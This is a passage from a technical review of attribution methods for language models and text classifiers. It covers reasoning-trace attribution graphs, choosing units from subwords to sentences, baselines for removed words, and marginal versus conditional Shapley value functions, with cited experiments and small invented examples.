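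The zero-score rule applies only if the measured values are exactly equal with and without the unit, and random answers rarely produce equal values. An irrelevant symptom can therefore get a non-zero score by chance. Saving the answers doesn't prevent this, because the lists with and without the symptom are different coalitions with separate answers.

### Reasoning that passes through generated text

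Models that reason step by step write a lot of text before their answer, and much of the prompt's influence passes through that text. Suppose a problem reads "Tom has 3 boxes of 4 pens. He gives away 5 pens." The model first writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 5 = 7". The second step no longer depends on the first sentence of the problem, because the model has already written the 12. Removing that sentence while keeping the generated text fixed might hardly change the probability of the answer, even though the model needed the sentence to calculate the 12.

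Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, deal with this by keeping track of how each generated passage depends on the earlier ones. They start with any ordinary attribution method and use it to score all the text that precedes each generated sentence, including earlier generated sentences. Then they replace negative scores with zero and divide each row of scores by its total, so that the row adds up to 1. With invented numbers, the table for the pens might look like this:

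| Generated sentence | "Tom has 3 boxes of 4 pens" | "He gives away 5 pens" | "3 × 4 = 12" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 4 = 12" | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| "12 − 5 = 7" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The next step passes the 0.6 back to the sentences that contributed to it. The first sentence of the problem gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64, and the second gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36. Earlier methods kept only the direct scores of 0.1 and 0.3, which ranked the second sentence higher.

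Longer reasoning has many such paths from the prompt to the answer. If A is the complete table of shares written as a square matrix, with rows of zeros for the prompt, then A² contains the influence that passes through one intermediate sentence, A³ through two, and so on. The sum A + A² + A³ + … equals A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, so a computer can find it in one calculation. To explain several output sentences together, Walker and Ewetz add up the rows for those sentences.

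They tested the method on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five basic attribution methods. In one test they inserted irrelevant sentences into mathematics problems and measured how many of the original sentences received a roughly equal share of the score. The graph did better than the basic method in 17 of 20 comparisons, by an average of 40%. The largest gains came where the basic method was weak. When the basic method was removing sentences, the measure rose from 0.19 to 0.44 on Qwen 3 4B, but with Integrated Gradients on Qwen 3 8B it stayed at 0.58. This test favours methods that spread their scores evenly, and the inserted text was simply "Unrelated sentence."

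In a second test, Walker and Ewetz deleted the highest-scoring prompt sentences first and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell. The graph did better in all 40 comparisons on the mathematics problems, by an average of 16%, and in all 40 with the 8-billion-parameter models on two other datasets, by an average of 11%. This test is better evidence that the graph describes the models' behaviour, because it does not assume that every sentence matters equally.

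The method depends on strong simplifications. It sets negative scores to zero because they made the totals unstable as they passed through the graph, but this removes evidence against the answer. Multiplying shares assumes that influence simply passes from sentence to sentence, which is not how a transformer calculates. Because every row adds up to 1, the prompt receives all the credit even when part of the answer came from the model's training.

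### When the model already knows the answer

Removing text leads to the opposite error, a low score for a passage that contains the answer. If a model can answer without the passage, deleting it changes little. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a manual page stating that a certain command works in version 1 of pandas, a Python library. A model that learned this in training may not need the page, and the page's low score would look just like an irrelevant page's.

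To study this, they fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity texts. They then built 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six relevant passages, three from the training texts and three from held-out texts. They ran four attribution methods, including ContextCite, which fits a linear model to the effects of removing passages, and compared the passage rankings before and after fine-tuning. Agreement was only between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most. The three methods that score passages by the probability of the response tended to give lower scores after fine-tuning. Scores from the fourth, which uses the model's internal vectors, changed only slightly.

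Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model had already learned, assuming that a relevant passage with little effect must be familiar. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

They interpret the changed rankings as a failure because they expect a passage that supports the answer to keep its score whether or not the model has seen it before. But if the score is meant to measure whether the response would change without the passage, it should fall once the model no longer needs the passage. Fine-tuning can also change how a model uses passages in general, so new knowledge may not explain the whole difference. The low scores become a problem when people treat them as a measure of support. A system that keeps only high-scoring passages as citations could discard the one a reader needs to check the answer.

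## Choosing the units: subwords, words, phrases, sentences and engineered features

An attribution gives each unit one number, so it cannot show what happened inside a unit. If the whole text "not good" is a single unit, its score is −1.5, the log-odds for the text minus those for an empty one. Every method whose scores add up to this difference gives the same answer, because there is only one unit. But the score doesn't show that "good" alone would have raised the log-odds by 2. Splitting the text into two words restores that detail, but the −3 must then be divided between them.

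Sarpong and Commey list possible units for large language models, from parts of words to whole documents. They add that even methods that score several levels at once require someone to choose the levels in advance.

### Engineered features

In a linear model over engineered features, the units are the model's own features, and each feature's weight times its value is its exact contribution to the log-odds. For example, the two-word feature "not good" gets its own score of −3, which a word-by-word explanation would have to include in the scores for "not" and "good".

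The same scores can reveal a mistake. The text "not very good" does not contain the sequence "not good", so that feature scores 0. If "very" has no weight, the log-odds are 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the model gives the review a 0.82 probability of being positive. An n-gram matches only its exact sequence of words, so a model needs very many n-grams to cover the ways people write. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million two-word sequences.

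A dictionary feature counts every match from a list of related terms, so a model that uses dictionaries needs fewer weights. Jandot, Simard and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Semantic Featuring for Text Classification*, compared dictionaries with ordinary word features for recognising web pages about health and about music. They built 27 dictionaries for health in 2.4 hours and 24 for music in 1.7 hours. The word-based models used almost 7,000 features each, even after compression.

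In identifying health pages, the dictionary model was 96.5% accurate and the word model 97.5%. Only about 4% of the test pages concerned health, so a classifier that always answered "no" would have been almost 96% accurate. A better measure is how often a model ranks a random health page above a random other page. The dictionary model did so 86.4% of the time and the word model 93.3%. For music the gap was smaller, with the dictionary model at 94.1% and the word model at 95.3%.

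A dictionary can also match words its author did not intend. A list of months contains "May", which matches "May I help you". The feature's score would still describe the calculation exactly, but its label, "months", would mislead the reader. Jandot and colleagues addressed this by training a second model to judge from the surrounding words whether "may" is a month. The ranking measure rose to 95.1% for health and 96.7% for music, above the word models. However, the feature's value now comes from another statistical model, which may itself need explaining.

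Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose that "customer" and "service" always occur together in the training reviews, once each. Weights of 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 5 and −3 all add 2 to the log-odds of every such review, so they fit the data equally well. Training procedures often penalise large weights, which favours 1 and 1. If the words almost always occur together, the few reviews that contain only one of them can determine the split, and a new sample of reviews can change it. Two models that make nearly identical predictions can therefore have very different attributions, even though each attribution is exact for its own model.

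### Subwords

A transformer takes tokens as input, so subwords are the smallest units a method can score without inventing new ones. For example, BERT's tokenizer splits "ailments" into "ai", "##lm" and "##ents", where "##" marks a piece that continues a word (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021, *More Than Words*).

Subwords are the units the model takes as input, and gradient methods score them directly. Subword scores can be useful when a fragment matters on its own, such as one number in the blood pressure reading "68/40". But most fragments mean little to a reader, and a perturbation method needs more runs of the model when there are more units. Deleting "##lm" from "ailments" leaves "aients", which is not a word, so the change in the model's output may be due more to the misspelling than to the missing piece. Delaunay used whole words as the main units and the model's own subwords as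 a check.

A name's score is often spread over several subword pieces. *DePass* (2025), which proposes a method for dividing credit among tokens, shows the actress Danielle Darrieux's name split into "Daniel", "le", "Dar", "rie" and "ux". Even if the name as a whole decides the output, each of the five pieces may score too low to stand out in a heat map.

Subword tokenization can hide negation in the same way. In *Revisiting subword tokenization*, Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024) studied 2,089 words with a negative prefix or suffix, such as "unintended". BERT's tokenizer splits "anticlinal" into "anti", "clin" and "al", but GPT-4's produces "antic", "l" and "inal". Even the best tokenizer they tested kept the negative part as a separate token in only about 75% of cases.

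The models mostly recognised the negation anyway. Smaller models reached more than 93% accuracy after training on part of the word list, and correct splits did not correlate significantly with correct answers. Still, adding a hyphen, as in "un-intended", improved both the splits and the answers, so tokenization probably has some effect. A split like "antic", "l", "inal" is a problem for attribution because it leaves no unit to which a method could assign the score for "anti", whether or not the model recognises the negation.

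### Merging subwords into words

Most people who want word scores compute subword scores first and then merge them. Here are three ways to merge the scores for the text "ailments persist". In this invented example, the three pieces of "ailments" score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, and "persist", which is one token, scores 0.8.

| Rule | "ailments" | "persist" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
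| Average | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Only summing the token scores always preserves their total, which is 2.6 here. Averaging them reverses the ranking in this example. Taking the maximum can reverse a sign. If the three pieces score −0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, their sum is −0.6 but their maximum is +0.2.

Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, summed the subword scores from SHAP for this reason. Zafar and colleagues averaged them for the heat maps in their human study. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) also averages subword scores, to find the most important words to alter when attacking a model, and argues that averaging makes a word's importance independent of tokenization.

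Averaging additive scores lowers the score of a word that the tokenizer splits. If "ailments" contributes 1.8, its average is 1.8 when the tokenizer keeps it whole and 0.6 when the tokenizer cuts it into three. Averaging is easier to justify for methods that only measure how sensitive the output is to each token, because those scores have no meaningful total to preserve and summing them would favour words with many pieces.

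The rule for merging token scores matters less when the merged units are about equally long. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) merges token scores into a score for each example in a prompt. One task gives a language model pairs such as "aa" and "aaaa", which fit both "add two letters" and "double the letters". Only the pair "vvv" and "vvvvv" distinguishes the two, so a good attribution should rank it near the top. Summing the token scores and taking their maximum led to the same overall trends. The examples within a task are similar in length, so neither merging rule gives any of them much of an advantage.

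Sentences vary widely in length. Walker and Ewetz averaged token scores to get the sentence scores for their graphs of step-by-step reasoning. Averaging gives a 40-token sentence and a 4-token sentence the same score if their average token scores are equal, although the longer sentence's sum is ten times as large.

### Adding up a sentence or removing it whole

A perturbation method can also remove a whole phrase or sentence at once instead of merging scores. This measures something different from the sum of the word scores, as the running example shows. When a method removes each word of "not good" separately, "not" scores −1.5 − 2 = −3.5 and "good" scores −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1, for a total of −4.5. But removing the whole phrase raises the log-odds by only 1.5, so the phrase scores −1.5. The sum counts the two-word feature's −3 twice, because removing either word removes that feature.

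Redundant text causes the opposite error. If two passages in a prompt contain the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both changes the answer. Each passage then scores 0 on its own, and combining those scores cannot recover the effect of the pair. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) examines this problem for a score based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With that score, a group always scores at least as high as any of its members. Scores based on log-odds have no such guarantee. For example, the phrase "not good" scores −1.5, while "not" alone scores −3.5.

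Shapley values avoid the double counting, but summing them over the words in a sentence can still give a different result from scoring the sentence as a whole. Suppose a model lowers the log-odds by 3 only if three words are all present, two in the first sentence and one in the second. With words as units, each word gets −1, so the sentences get −2 and −1. With sentences as units, the effect requires both sentences equally, so each gets −1.5.

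An early experiment suggests that summing word scores to score a longer piece of text loses accuracy in practice. *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (2019) tested recurrent networks, an older type of language model, on 142 film-review texts with two parts joined by "but". The test deleted the part with the highest score. Methods that could score only words, and so needed their scores summed for each part, did not identify the important part very faithfully. The paper attributes this to errors in the word scores carrying over into the sum.

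### Tokens against sentences: the 2021 experiments

Zafar and colleagues conducted the most thorough comparison of tokens and sentences, using BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both. These models predate today's chatbots, but the test design is still instructive. The texts were IMDB film reviews, medical abstracts, and Wikipedia articles that the models had to classify as promotional or neutral. For the main results, the researchers used SHAP and removed sentences whole.

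All the computational tests compare two attributions of the same text. They take the top quarter of the units in each attribution, then divide the number of units in both sets by the number in at least one. The result is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no units.

In the first test, the researchers trained the same model twice from different random starting weights. The two versions agreed on 97–98% of the IMDB reviews, so the researchers expected similar attributions. With BERT, the top sentences were identical for 53% of the reviews, while the top tokens were never identical.

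The second test compares a trained model with an "untrained" one, whose layers after the language encoder have random weights. The attributions should differ, since a method that gives the same scores for both models cannot be describing the classifier. With BERT on IMDB, the two models had no top sentences in common for 49% of the reviews, and no top tokens in common for 8%.

The third test runs SHAP ten times on the same model and text. SHAP samples only some of the possible coalitions, so its scores vary, and more overlap between runs is better. The table shows the median overlap for sentences minus that for tokens, in points out of 100, with the lowest and highest results among the four models.

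| Texts | Different starting weights (higher is better for sentences) | Untrained model (lower is better for sentences) | Repeated SHAP runs (higher is better for sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews, about 10 sentences | +5 to +22 | −17 to +14 | +62 to +67 |
| Medical abstracts, about 8 sentences | +9 to +17 | −17 to +2 | +25 to +65 |
| Wikipedia articles, about 117 sentences | −25 to −4 | −44 to −6 | +12 to +36 |

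Sentences did better in 8 of the 12 combinations in the first test, 10 in the second and all 12 in the third. The four exceptions in the first test were the four models on Wikipedia articles.

Some of this advantage comes from having fewer units. The top quarter of a ten-sentence review is two or three sentences. Two random pairs of sentences from ten share no sentence 62% of the time, so the 49% in the untrained-model test is no evidence that sentence scores describe the classifier better. Two random pairs are identical only about 2% of the time, so chance cannot explain the 53% of identical sets in the first test. But one changed unit breaks a match, and a change is far more likely among dozens of tokens than among two sentences.

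The first test also assumes that two models with the same predictions should have the same explanation. If training divided the weight between "customer" and "service" differently in two linear models, even exact attributions would fail the test. A low overlap can therefore mean either that the method is unreliable or that the models work differently.

The stability in the third result came from giving SHAP fewer units to score, not from showing the reader sentences. The researchers allowed SHAP 2,048 coalitions plus two for each unit. That is enough to cover all 1,024 coalitions of ten sentences, but almost none of the coalitions of a few hundred tokens. When the researchers instead summed token scores to get sentence scores, sentences varied more than tokens in 8 of the 12 combinations.

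Sentence scores did less well with Integrated Gradients, which obtains them only by summing token scores. On the untrained-model test, they did worse than the token scores in 10 of 12 combinations.

Sentences are also less precise. In another test, the researchers removed the highest-scoring units in turn until BERT's classification of an IMDB review changed. With SHAP, this meant removing 15% of the text when the units were tokens and 61% when they were sentences, because removing a sentence also removes many irrelevant words. When sentences were ranked by the sum of their token scores, the figure rose to 68%, and summed scores did worse than direct sentence scores for every model and dataset. This supports scoring sentences by removing them whole, although the test also removes whole sentences and so favours scores computed that way.

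### Whether sentences help people

In the human study, paid online workers each read 50 texts and judged which label was correct. Some saw no highlighting, some saw highlighted words and others saw highlighted sentences. For both words and sentences, the researchers highlighted 10% of each text, cutting off sentences that exceeded this limit.

| Highlighting | IMDB accuracy | IMDB time for 50 texts | Wikipedia accuracy | Wikipedia time for 50 texts |
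|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 2,111 s | 62% | 2,292 s |
| Words | 80% | 2,084 s | 61% | 3,134 s |
| Sentences | 84% | 2,104 s | 65% | 2,047 s |

Sentences did better than words on both datasets, but on IMDB people were most accurate with no highlighting. Zafar and colleagues suggest that reviews are easy to judge without help, whereas promotional articles are hard to recognise. They also measured how much information a worker's answers provided per second, which combines accuracy and time. On Wikipedia articles, this was more than twice as high with sentences as with words.

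They conclude that sentences are significantly easier for people to use, but their statistics do not support this for accuracy. The p-values for comparing sentences with words were 0.03 for IMDB and 0.10 for Wikipedia, both above the threshold of 0.017 they had set. These p-values are probably too low, because the 2,150 answers about IMDB came from only 43 completed surveys, and 50 answers from one person are not independent.

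The study measured whether highlighting helps people find the right label. It does not show whether they understood the model better. A highlighted sentence could help simply because it is easier to read than scattered words.

*Tokengeist* (2026) found that the better unit also depends on the attribution method, at least for conversations with AI agents. Attention-based scores worked better with sentences, because attention weights tend to concentrate on punctuation and special tokens, and averaging over a sentence reduces the effect of those tokens. Another method, AttnTrace, did better with words. On one benchmark, its most thorough version found 28 percentage points more of the true sources with words than with sentences. But AttnTrace repeats its calculation more often when there are more units, and the paper used sentences because words took too long.

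### From paragraphs down to words

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, combine large and small units in a procedure called MExGen. It divides a text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. MExGen scores the large units first, then splits only the highest-scoring ones and scores the text again. The result might be separate scores for a few phrases and a single score for each of the many sentences that were not split.

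To find phrases, MExGen uses a parser, a program that links each word to the word it depends on grammatically, forming a tree. MExGen treats a branch of up to ten words as a phrase and divides longer branches further. It then joins fragments that make little sense alone, for example attaching "to" to "the store".

The saving depends on how many runs of the model each unit requires. Instead of exact Shapley values, Monteiro Paes and colleagues chose methods whose cost grows only in proportion to the number of units. One of them, C-LIME, fits a linear model to about ten altered texts per unit and never changes more than three units at a time. For a text of 30 sentences with 20 words each, the approximate costs would be:

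| Procedure | Units scored | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 600 | 6,000 |
| Sentences only | 30 | 300 |
| Sentences, then the words of three sentences | 30, then 87 | 300 + 870 = 1,170 |

In the second round, the 87 units are the 60 words of the three chosen sentences plus the other 27 sentences.

The researchers tested MExGen on summarisation and on answering questions about a given passage. They removed the highest-scoring parts of the input, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how much the output changed. With C-LIME, MExGen did better than PartitionSHAP, a method from the SHAP package that groups tokens automatically, in all five combinations of model and dataset. For DistilBart, a small summarisation model, MExGen scored 14.7 to PartitionSHAP's 10.7 on one dataset and 13.5 to 9.7 on another. For the much larger Flan-UL2, the gains were only 1.3 and 1.0. PartitionSHAP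 also calculates its scores differently, so these figures do not show how much the choice of units contributed.

Searching from coarse to fine can overlook important words. Suppose one word in a sentence raises the log-odds by 4 and another lowers them by 4. The whole sentence scores about 0, so MExGen never splits it, and neither word appears in the explanation. Scoring all the words would have revealed both.

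In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company, 56.2% preferred the extra detail of explanations with several levels, and 43.8% preferred sentences only. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Units that the user defines

A sentence may contain only one relevant phrase, and a parser can't identify which phrases matter for a given question. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users define the units. The tool starts with words, sentences or paragraphs, and users can then select a piece of text and make it a separate unit. CafGa removes units in different combinations, generates ten answers with the model for each combination and counts how many satisfy a condition, such as containing "no". It then estimates SHAP scores for the units.

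In their example, GPT-4o mini correctly decides not to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who dislikes raw meat. When the user scored whole sentences, those about the tartare and the customer's taste scored highest, but the user could not tell whether the model had taken into account that tartare was the only dish. The user therefore separated phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish". Both scored high, and the tool's measure of fidelity, which is based on removing and adding units in order of their scores, rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

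In the user study, ten people, six of whom had experience with machine learning, created explanations for five kinds of task. Four experts then compared these with explanations from MExGen and PartitionSHAP and chose the most helpful of each three. They preferred the human-made units 64% of the time, MExGen 28% and PartitionSHAP 8%. On questions that require combining several facts, they preferred the human-made units 75% of the time, the highest share for any task. The people without machine-learning experience rated the tool 3.0 out of 7 for ease of use, while the others rated it 5.0, but both groups found it helpful for understanding the model.

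Four judges are too few for firm conclusions, and "most helpful" is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Users who can redraw the units can also keep changing them until the heat map highlights a phrase they expected to matter. The fidelity measure is meant to prevent this, but Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that it is partly circular, since the scores and the test are both computed by removing text.

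### A rule of choice

If the model uses engineered features, they should be the units. Otherwise, the choice depends first on what the user wants to learn, which limits how large the units can be. Someone looking for a suspicious word, such as "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, needs word scores even for a long text, because a sentence score wouldn't show which word was responsible. Sentence or passage scores are enough for finding the passage an answer came from.

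The length of the text then determines what is affordable, and the reader determines how to present the result.

| Situation | Units |
|---|---|
| One or two sentences, any reader | Words, with subword scores summed if the method is additive |
| A short text with negation or fixed expressions | Words, plus a separate score for the whole phrase |
| Several paragraphs | Sentences first, then phrases or words in the highest-scoring ones |
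| A long document or many retrieved passages | Passages first, then sentences |
| A developer investigating odd spellings, numbers or names | Subwords |

For "not good", following the second row means reporting −1.5 for the phrase alongside the method's scores for "not" and "good". The phrase score does not depend on how the method divides the −3, so a reader can rely on it even when two methods score the words differently. To guard against redrawing the units, users should choose them before seeing any scores and report any later change with the result.

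## Deciding what it means for a word to be absent

Removing "not" from "not good" gives "not" a score of −3.5, but comparing the phrase with a different text would give the word a different score. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that a word can only be important relative to a text that lacks it, yet people often present attributions without mentioning any comparison.

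In a model that counts words, an absent word has a count of zero. A transformer has no equivalent value. It takes in a sequence of vectors, and any vector put in place of a removed word is itself an input with some effect on the output.

### Five ways to remove one word

The table shows five ways of removing "not" from "The film was not good". The symbol ▢ stands for a placeholder.

| Treatment | What the model receives | What the comparison tests |
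|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The film was good | Whether the output differs for the shorter sentence |
| Mask, padding or unknown-word token | The film was ▢ good | Whether "not" has a different effect from this placeholder |
| Zero or average vector | The same sentence, with a vector in place of "not" that belongs to no word | Whether "not" has a different effect from that vector |
| Random word | The film was carpet good | What "not" contributes compared with words in general |
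| Word likely in context | The film was very good | What "not" contributes beyond what the other words imply |

Deletion produces a fluent sentence here, but deleting "good" would leave "The film was not". Deleting a word also moves all later words one position earlier.

Replacing a word with a placeholder token keeps the other words in their positions, but each kind of placeholder already has another use. BERT is pretrained to predict the words hidden by its mask token, but a classifier built on BERT is normally not trained on texts containing that token. Padding fills up short texts so that they can be processed together with longer ones, and the unknown-word token stands for a word outside the vocabulary, not for a missing word. Models that only predict the next token, such as GPT-2, have no mask token.

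Papers also use "zero" in two senses. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, mean token number 0, BERT's padding token, while Hase and colleagues mean a vector of zeros. Ordinary training doesn't teach a model that a vector of zeros means "no word here". An average of all token vectors has more typical values, but ordinary training doesn't teach a model to treat it as a missing word either.

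Gradient methods that follow a path from a baseline to the text also require this choice. Zafar and colleagues used the unknown-word token both for SHAP and as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, while Hase and colleagues used a baseline of repeated mask tokens. Chen, Zheng and Ji used padding in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020), and note that averaging over random words from the dataset is an alternative that requires more computation.

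In the small "not good" model, deleting "not" or replacing it with a placeholder or a random word gives it a score of −3.5, because words without a weight don't affect the model's output. Replacing "not" with likely words gives a different score. Suppose a language model fills the gap before "good" with "very" or "really" 70% of the time and with "not" 30% of the time. The average log-odds are then 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1.5) = 0.95, so "not" scores −1.5 − 0.95 = −2.45. This score is closer to zero because the replacement is sometimes "not" itself.

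### Texts unlike anything in the training data

An input is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the data the model was trained on. "The film was carpet good" is an example, and so is any sentence with a padding token in the middle. The model's output for such a text may be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary language.

Kim and colleagues give the example of "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rated positive with probability 0.979. Replacing the second comma with padding lowered the probability to 0.890, a drop of 1.75 in log-odds, which would make the comma look important. But replacing the same comma with "a" lowered it only to 0.977, so the padding token probably caused most of the first drop, not the loss of the comma.

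A model can also be too confident on strange inputs. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the word with the lowest importance score as long as the model's answer stayed the same. One model answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about Tesla. When only the word "did" was left of the question, the model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

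On average, the questions shrank to 2.3 words. People who answered the shortened questions scored 32 out of 100, compared with 81 for the full ones. When they had to choose, they preferred a shortened question to one with words removed at random only 54% of the time.

Feng and colleagues blame the models' overconfidence, because ordinary training never teaches a model to give uncertain predictions on nonsense. In one case, the method removed "Broncos" first from "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", although the paragraph described two teams. They consider the low score for "Broncos" correct, because the model did not need the word. They then trained the models to be uncertain about shortened inputs, which raised the average length of a shortened question to 5.0 words with no loss of accuracy on normal questions.

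These models predate BERT, but Hase and colleagues found similar behaviour in BERT three years later. Using a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, they searched for the 5% to 50% of tokens that best preserved the model's answer. On average, BERT was 1.65 percentage points more confident with these fragments than with the full text.

Hase and colleagues reject the common objection that, with out-of-distribution inputs, nobody can tell whether the missing word or the strangeness of the text changed the output. For a given trained model, they argue, the replacement unambiguously changed it. They object to these inputs because people expect an explanation to describe what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words by sentiment, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with the mask token. The classifier never saw that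 token during that training, so its output for the token depends largely on accidents such as the random starting weights, and every score is calculated from that output.

One remedy is to add a second copy of each training text, with the same label but most of its tokens removed at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing tokens. Because the remedy produces a new model, it cannot be used to explain one that is already in use. It also changes what a gap means, because the model learns to guess the label from the remaining words. This brings its output closer to an average over the texts that could have filled the gaps.

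### Filling the gap with likely words

Kim and colleagues tried to keep the altered texts realistic without retraining the classifier. They asked BERT which tokens could fill the gap and averaged the classifier's output over them, weighting each token by its probability:

P(class | text without word i) = Σ_w P(w | other words) × P(class | text with w in place of word i)

BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, so the method skipped any token with a probability below 0.00001. With this method, words that people had labelled neutral received an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when padding replaced them. Harbecke and Alt (2020) proposed a similar method the same year in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, because removing words often leaves ungrammatical text.

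In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found a serious flaw in this approach. In a sentence that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.98. The replacement is therefore almost always the original word, and "stepping" scores close to zero however much the classifier relies on it. The score stayed near zero even when they randomized the weights of the classifier's last layer.

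They also showed that the test behind Kim and colleagues' main comparison favoured the new method, because the test and the method both used BERT to replace words. On four other measures, they found no evidence that the new method was better than deleting the word. Realistic replacements did help LIME, which removes about half the words at once, on tests that retrained the classifier, but they did not bring its scores closer to human annotations. Strange text is probably a bigger problem when many words are missing.

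Replacing missing words with realistic ones can also cause problems. Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and compared classifiers' accuracy under five ways of handling the gaps. Filling them with BERT's suggestions often left accuracy more than 10 points below the best method, which was always either inserting a mask token or blocking attention to the missing tokens. They interpreted lower accuracy as a sign of stranger input. But replacing half the words in a text may change its meaning, in which case the classifier is right to change its answer.

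### Marginal and conditional value functions

Methods that remove several words at once need a value function, a rule that gives the target's value for every coalition of words that remain. Let f be the target, x_S the words in coalition S, b the baseline's values for the missing words, and u one possible way of filling all the gaps. The three main choices are:

- Baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, b)
- Marginal: v(S) = Σ_u P(u) × f(x_S, u)
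- Conditional: v(S) = Σ_u P(u | x_S) × f(x_S, u)

The marginal function fills in the missing words from the data without regard to the words that remain, while the conditional function takes the remaining words into account. Some papers call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold", where the manifold is the set of realistic inputs.

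Suppose a model outputs 1 if the word "San" is present and 0 otherwise. Replacing "San" in "San Francisco" with a random word gives an output of about 0, because "San" is rare in general. But the word before "Francisco" is almost certainly "San", so a replacement chosen to fit the context gives an output of about 1.

| Words kept | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
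| San | 1 | 1 |
| Francisco | 0 | 1 |
| San Francisco | 1 | 1 |

With the marginal function, "San" adds 1 whether it comes first or second and "Francisco" adds nothing, so their Shapley values are 1 and 0. With the conditional function, whichever word comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each word a Shapley value of 0.5, even though the model's output does not depend on "Francisco".

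Removing one word at a time and filling the gap with likely replacements gives yet another answer. If "San" is removed, the likely replacement is "San" again, because "Francisco" follows the gap, so the output doesn't change. Removing "Francisco" doesn't change the output either. Both words score 0, for the same reason as "stepping".

### Whether an unused word deserves credit

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional function, but approximated it with the marginal one because it was easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that SHAP should have been defined with the marginal function. In their view, an attribution should measure how a program's output changes when someone changes its inputs, regardless of the statistics of English. "San" and "Francisco" usually appear together, but anyone can type one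 without the other, and only "San" affects the output.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows how conditional scores could mislead an auditor. If a company removes a sensitive feature from its model, the feature may still receive a large score and make the model look biased. The paper's linear model of diabetes used only three of ten features, but the conditional function also gave non-zero scores to the other seven.

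They also found that the conditional function is hard to estimate from data. If nobody else in the dataset shares any of a patient's exact values, fixing one value leaves only that patient, and all features get equal scores. Text has a similar problem, because few other reviews contain the same words in the same places.

The best argument for conditional scores is that they describe how a model behaves on realistic inputs, regardless of how its developers built it. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then retrained it to hide its dependence on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The marginal score for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, while the conditional scores stayed similar. An auditor relying on marginal scores would have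 approved the retrained model, even though its predictions had barely changed.

Frye and colleagues also object to testing models on impossible inputs. In an artificial dataset, they made outliers by changing 5 of 20 features, so they knew which features the explanation should rank highest. Marginal scores put the wrong features in the top five in a quarter of cases when there was little noise and in two-thirds when there was the most. Conditional scores produced far fewer errors.

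Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change, and resetting the features with the highest marginal scores to their averages lowered the predicted risk much faster than resetting those with the highest conditional scores. This result is almost guaranteed, since for a linear model a feature's marginal score is the change from resetting it. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares less about one particular model. In a simulation with 40 relevant genes out of 1,000, conditional scores found more of the relevant genes than marginal scores did.

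The dispute is unsettled. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, warns that marginal values can mislead when features depend strongly on each other. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, criticise both sides and propose changing the inputs directly but evaluating the model only on realistic ones. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes causal influence from statistical association and usefulness for prediction. On that view, "Francisco" has no causal influence on the "San" model's output but is useful for predicting it.

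The marginal or baseline function is the better default for debugging a text classifier, because a conditional score of 0.5 for "Francisco" would suggest an edit that doesn't change the output. Conditional scores are more useful for checking whether a model could be getting sensitive information from words that imply it.

### Averaging over every possible token

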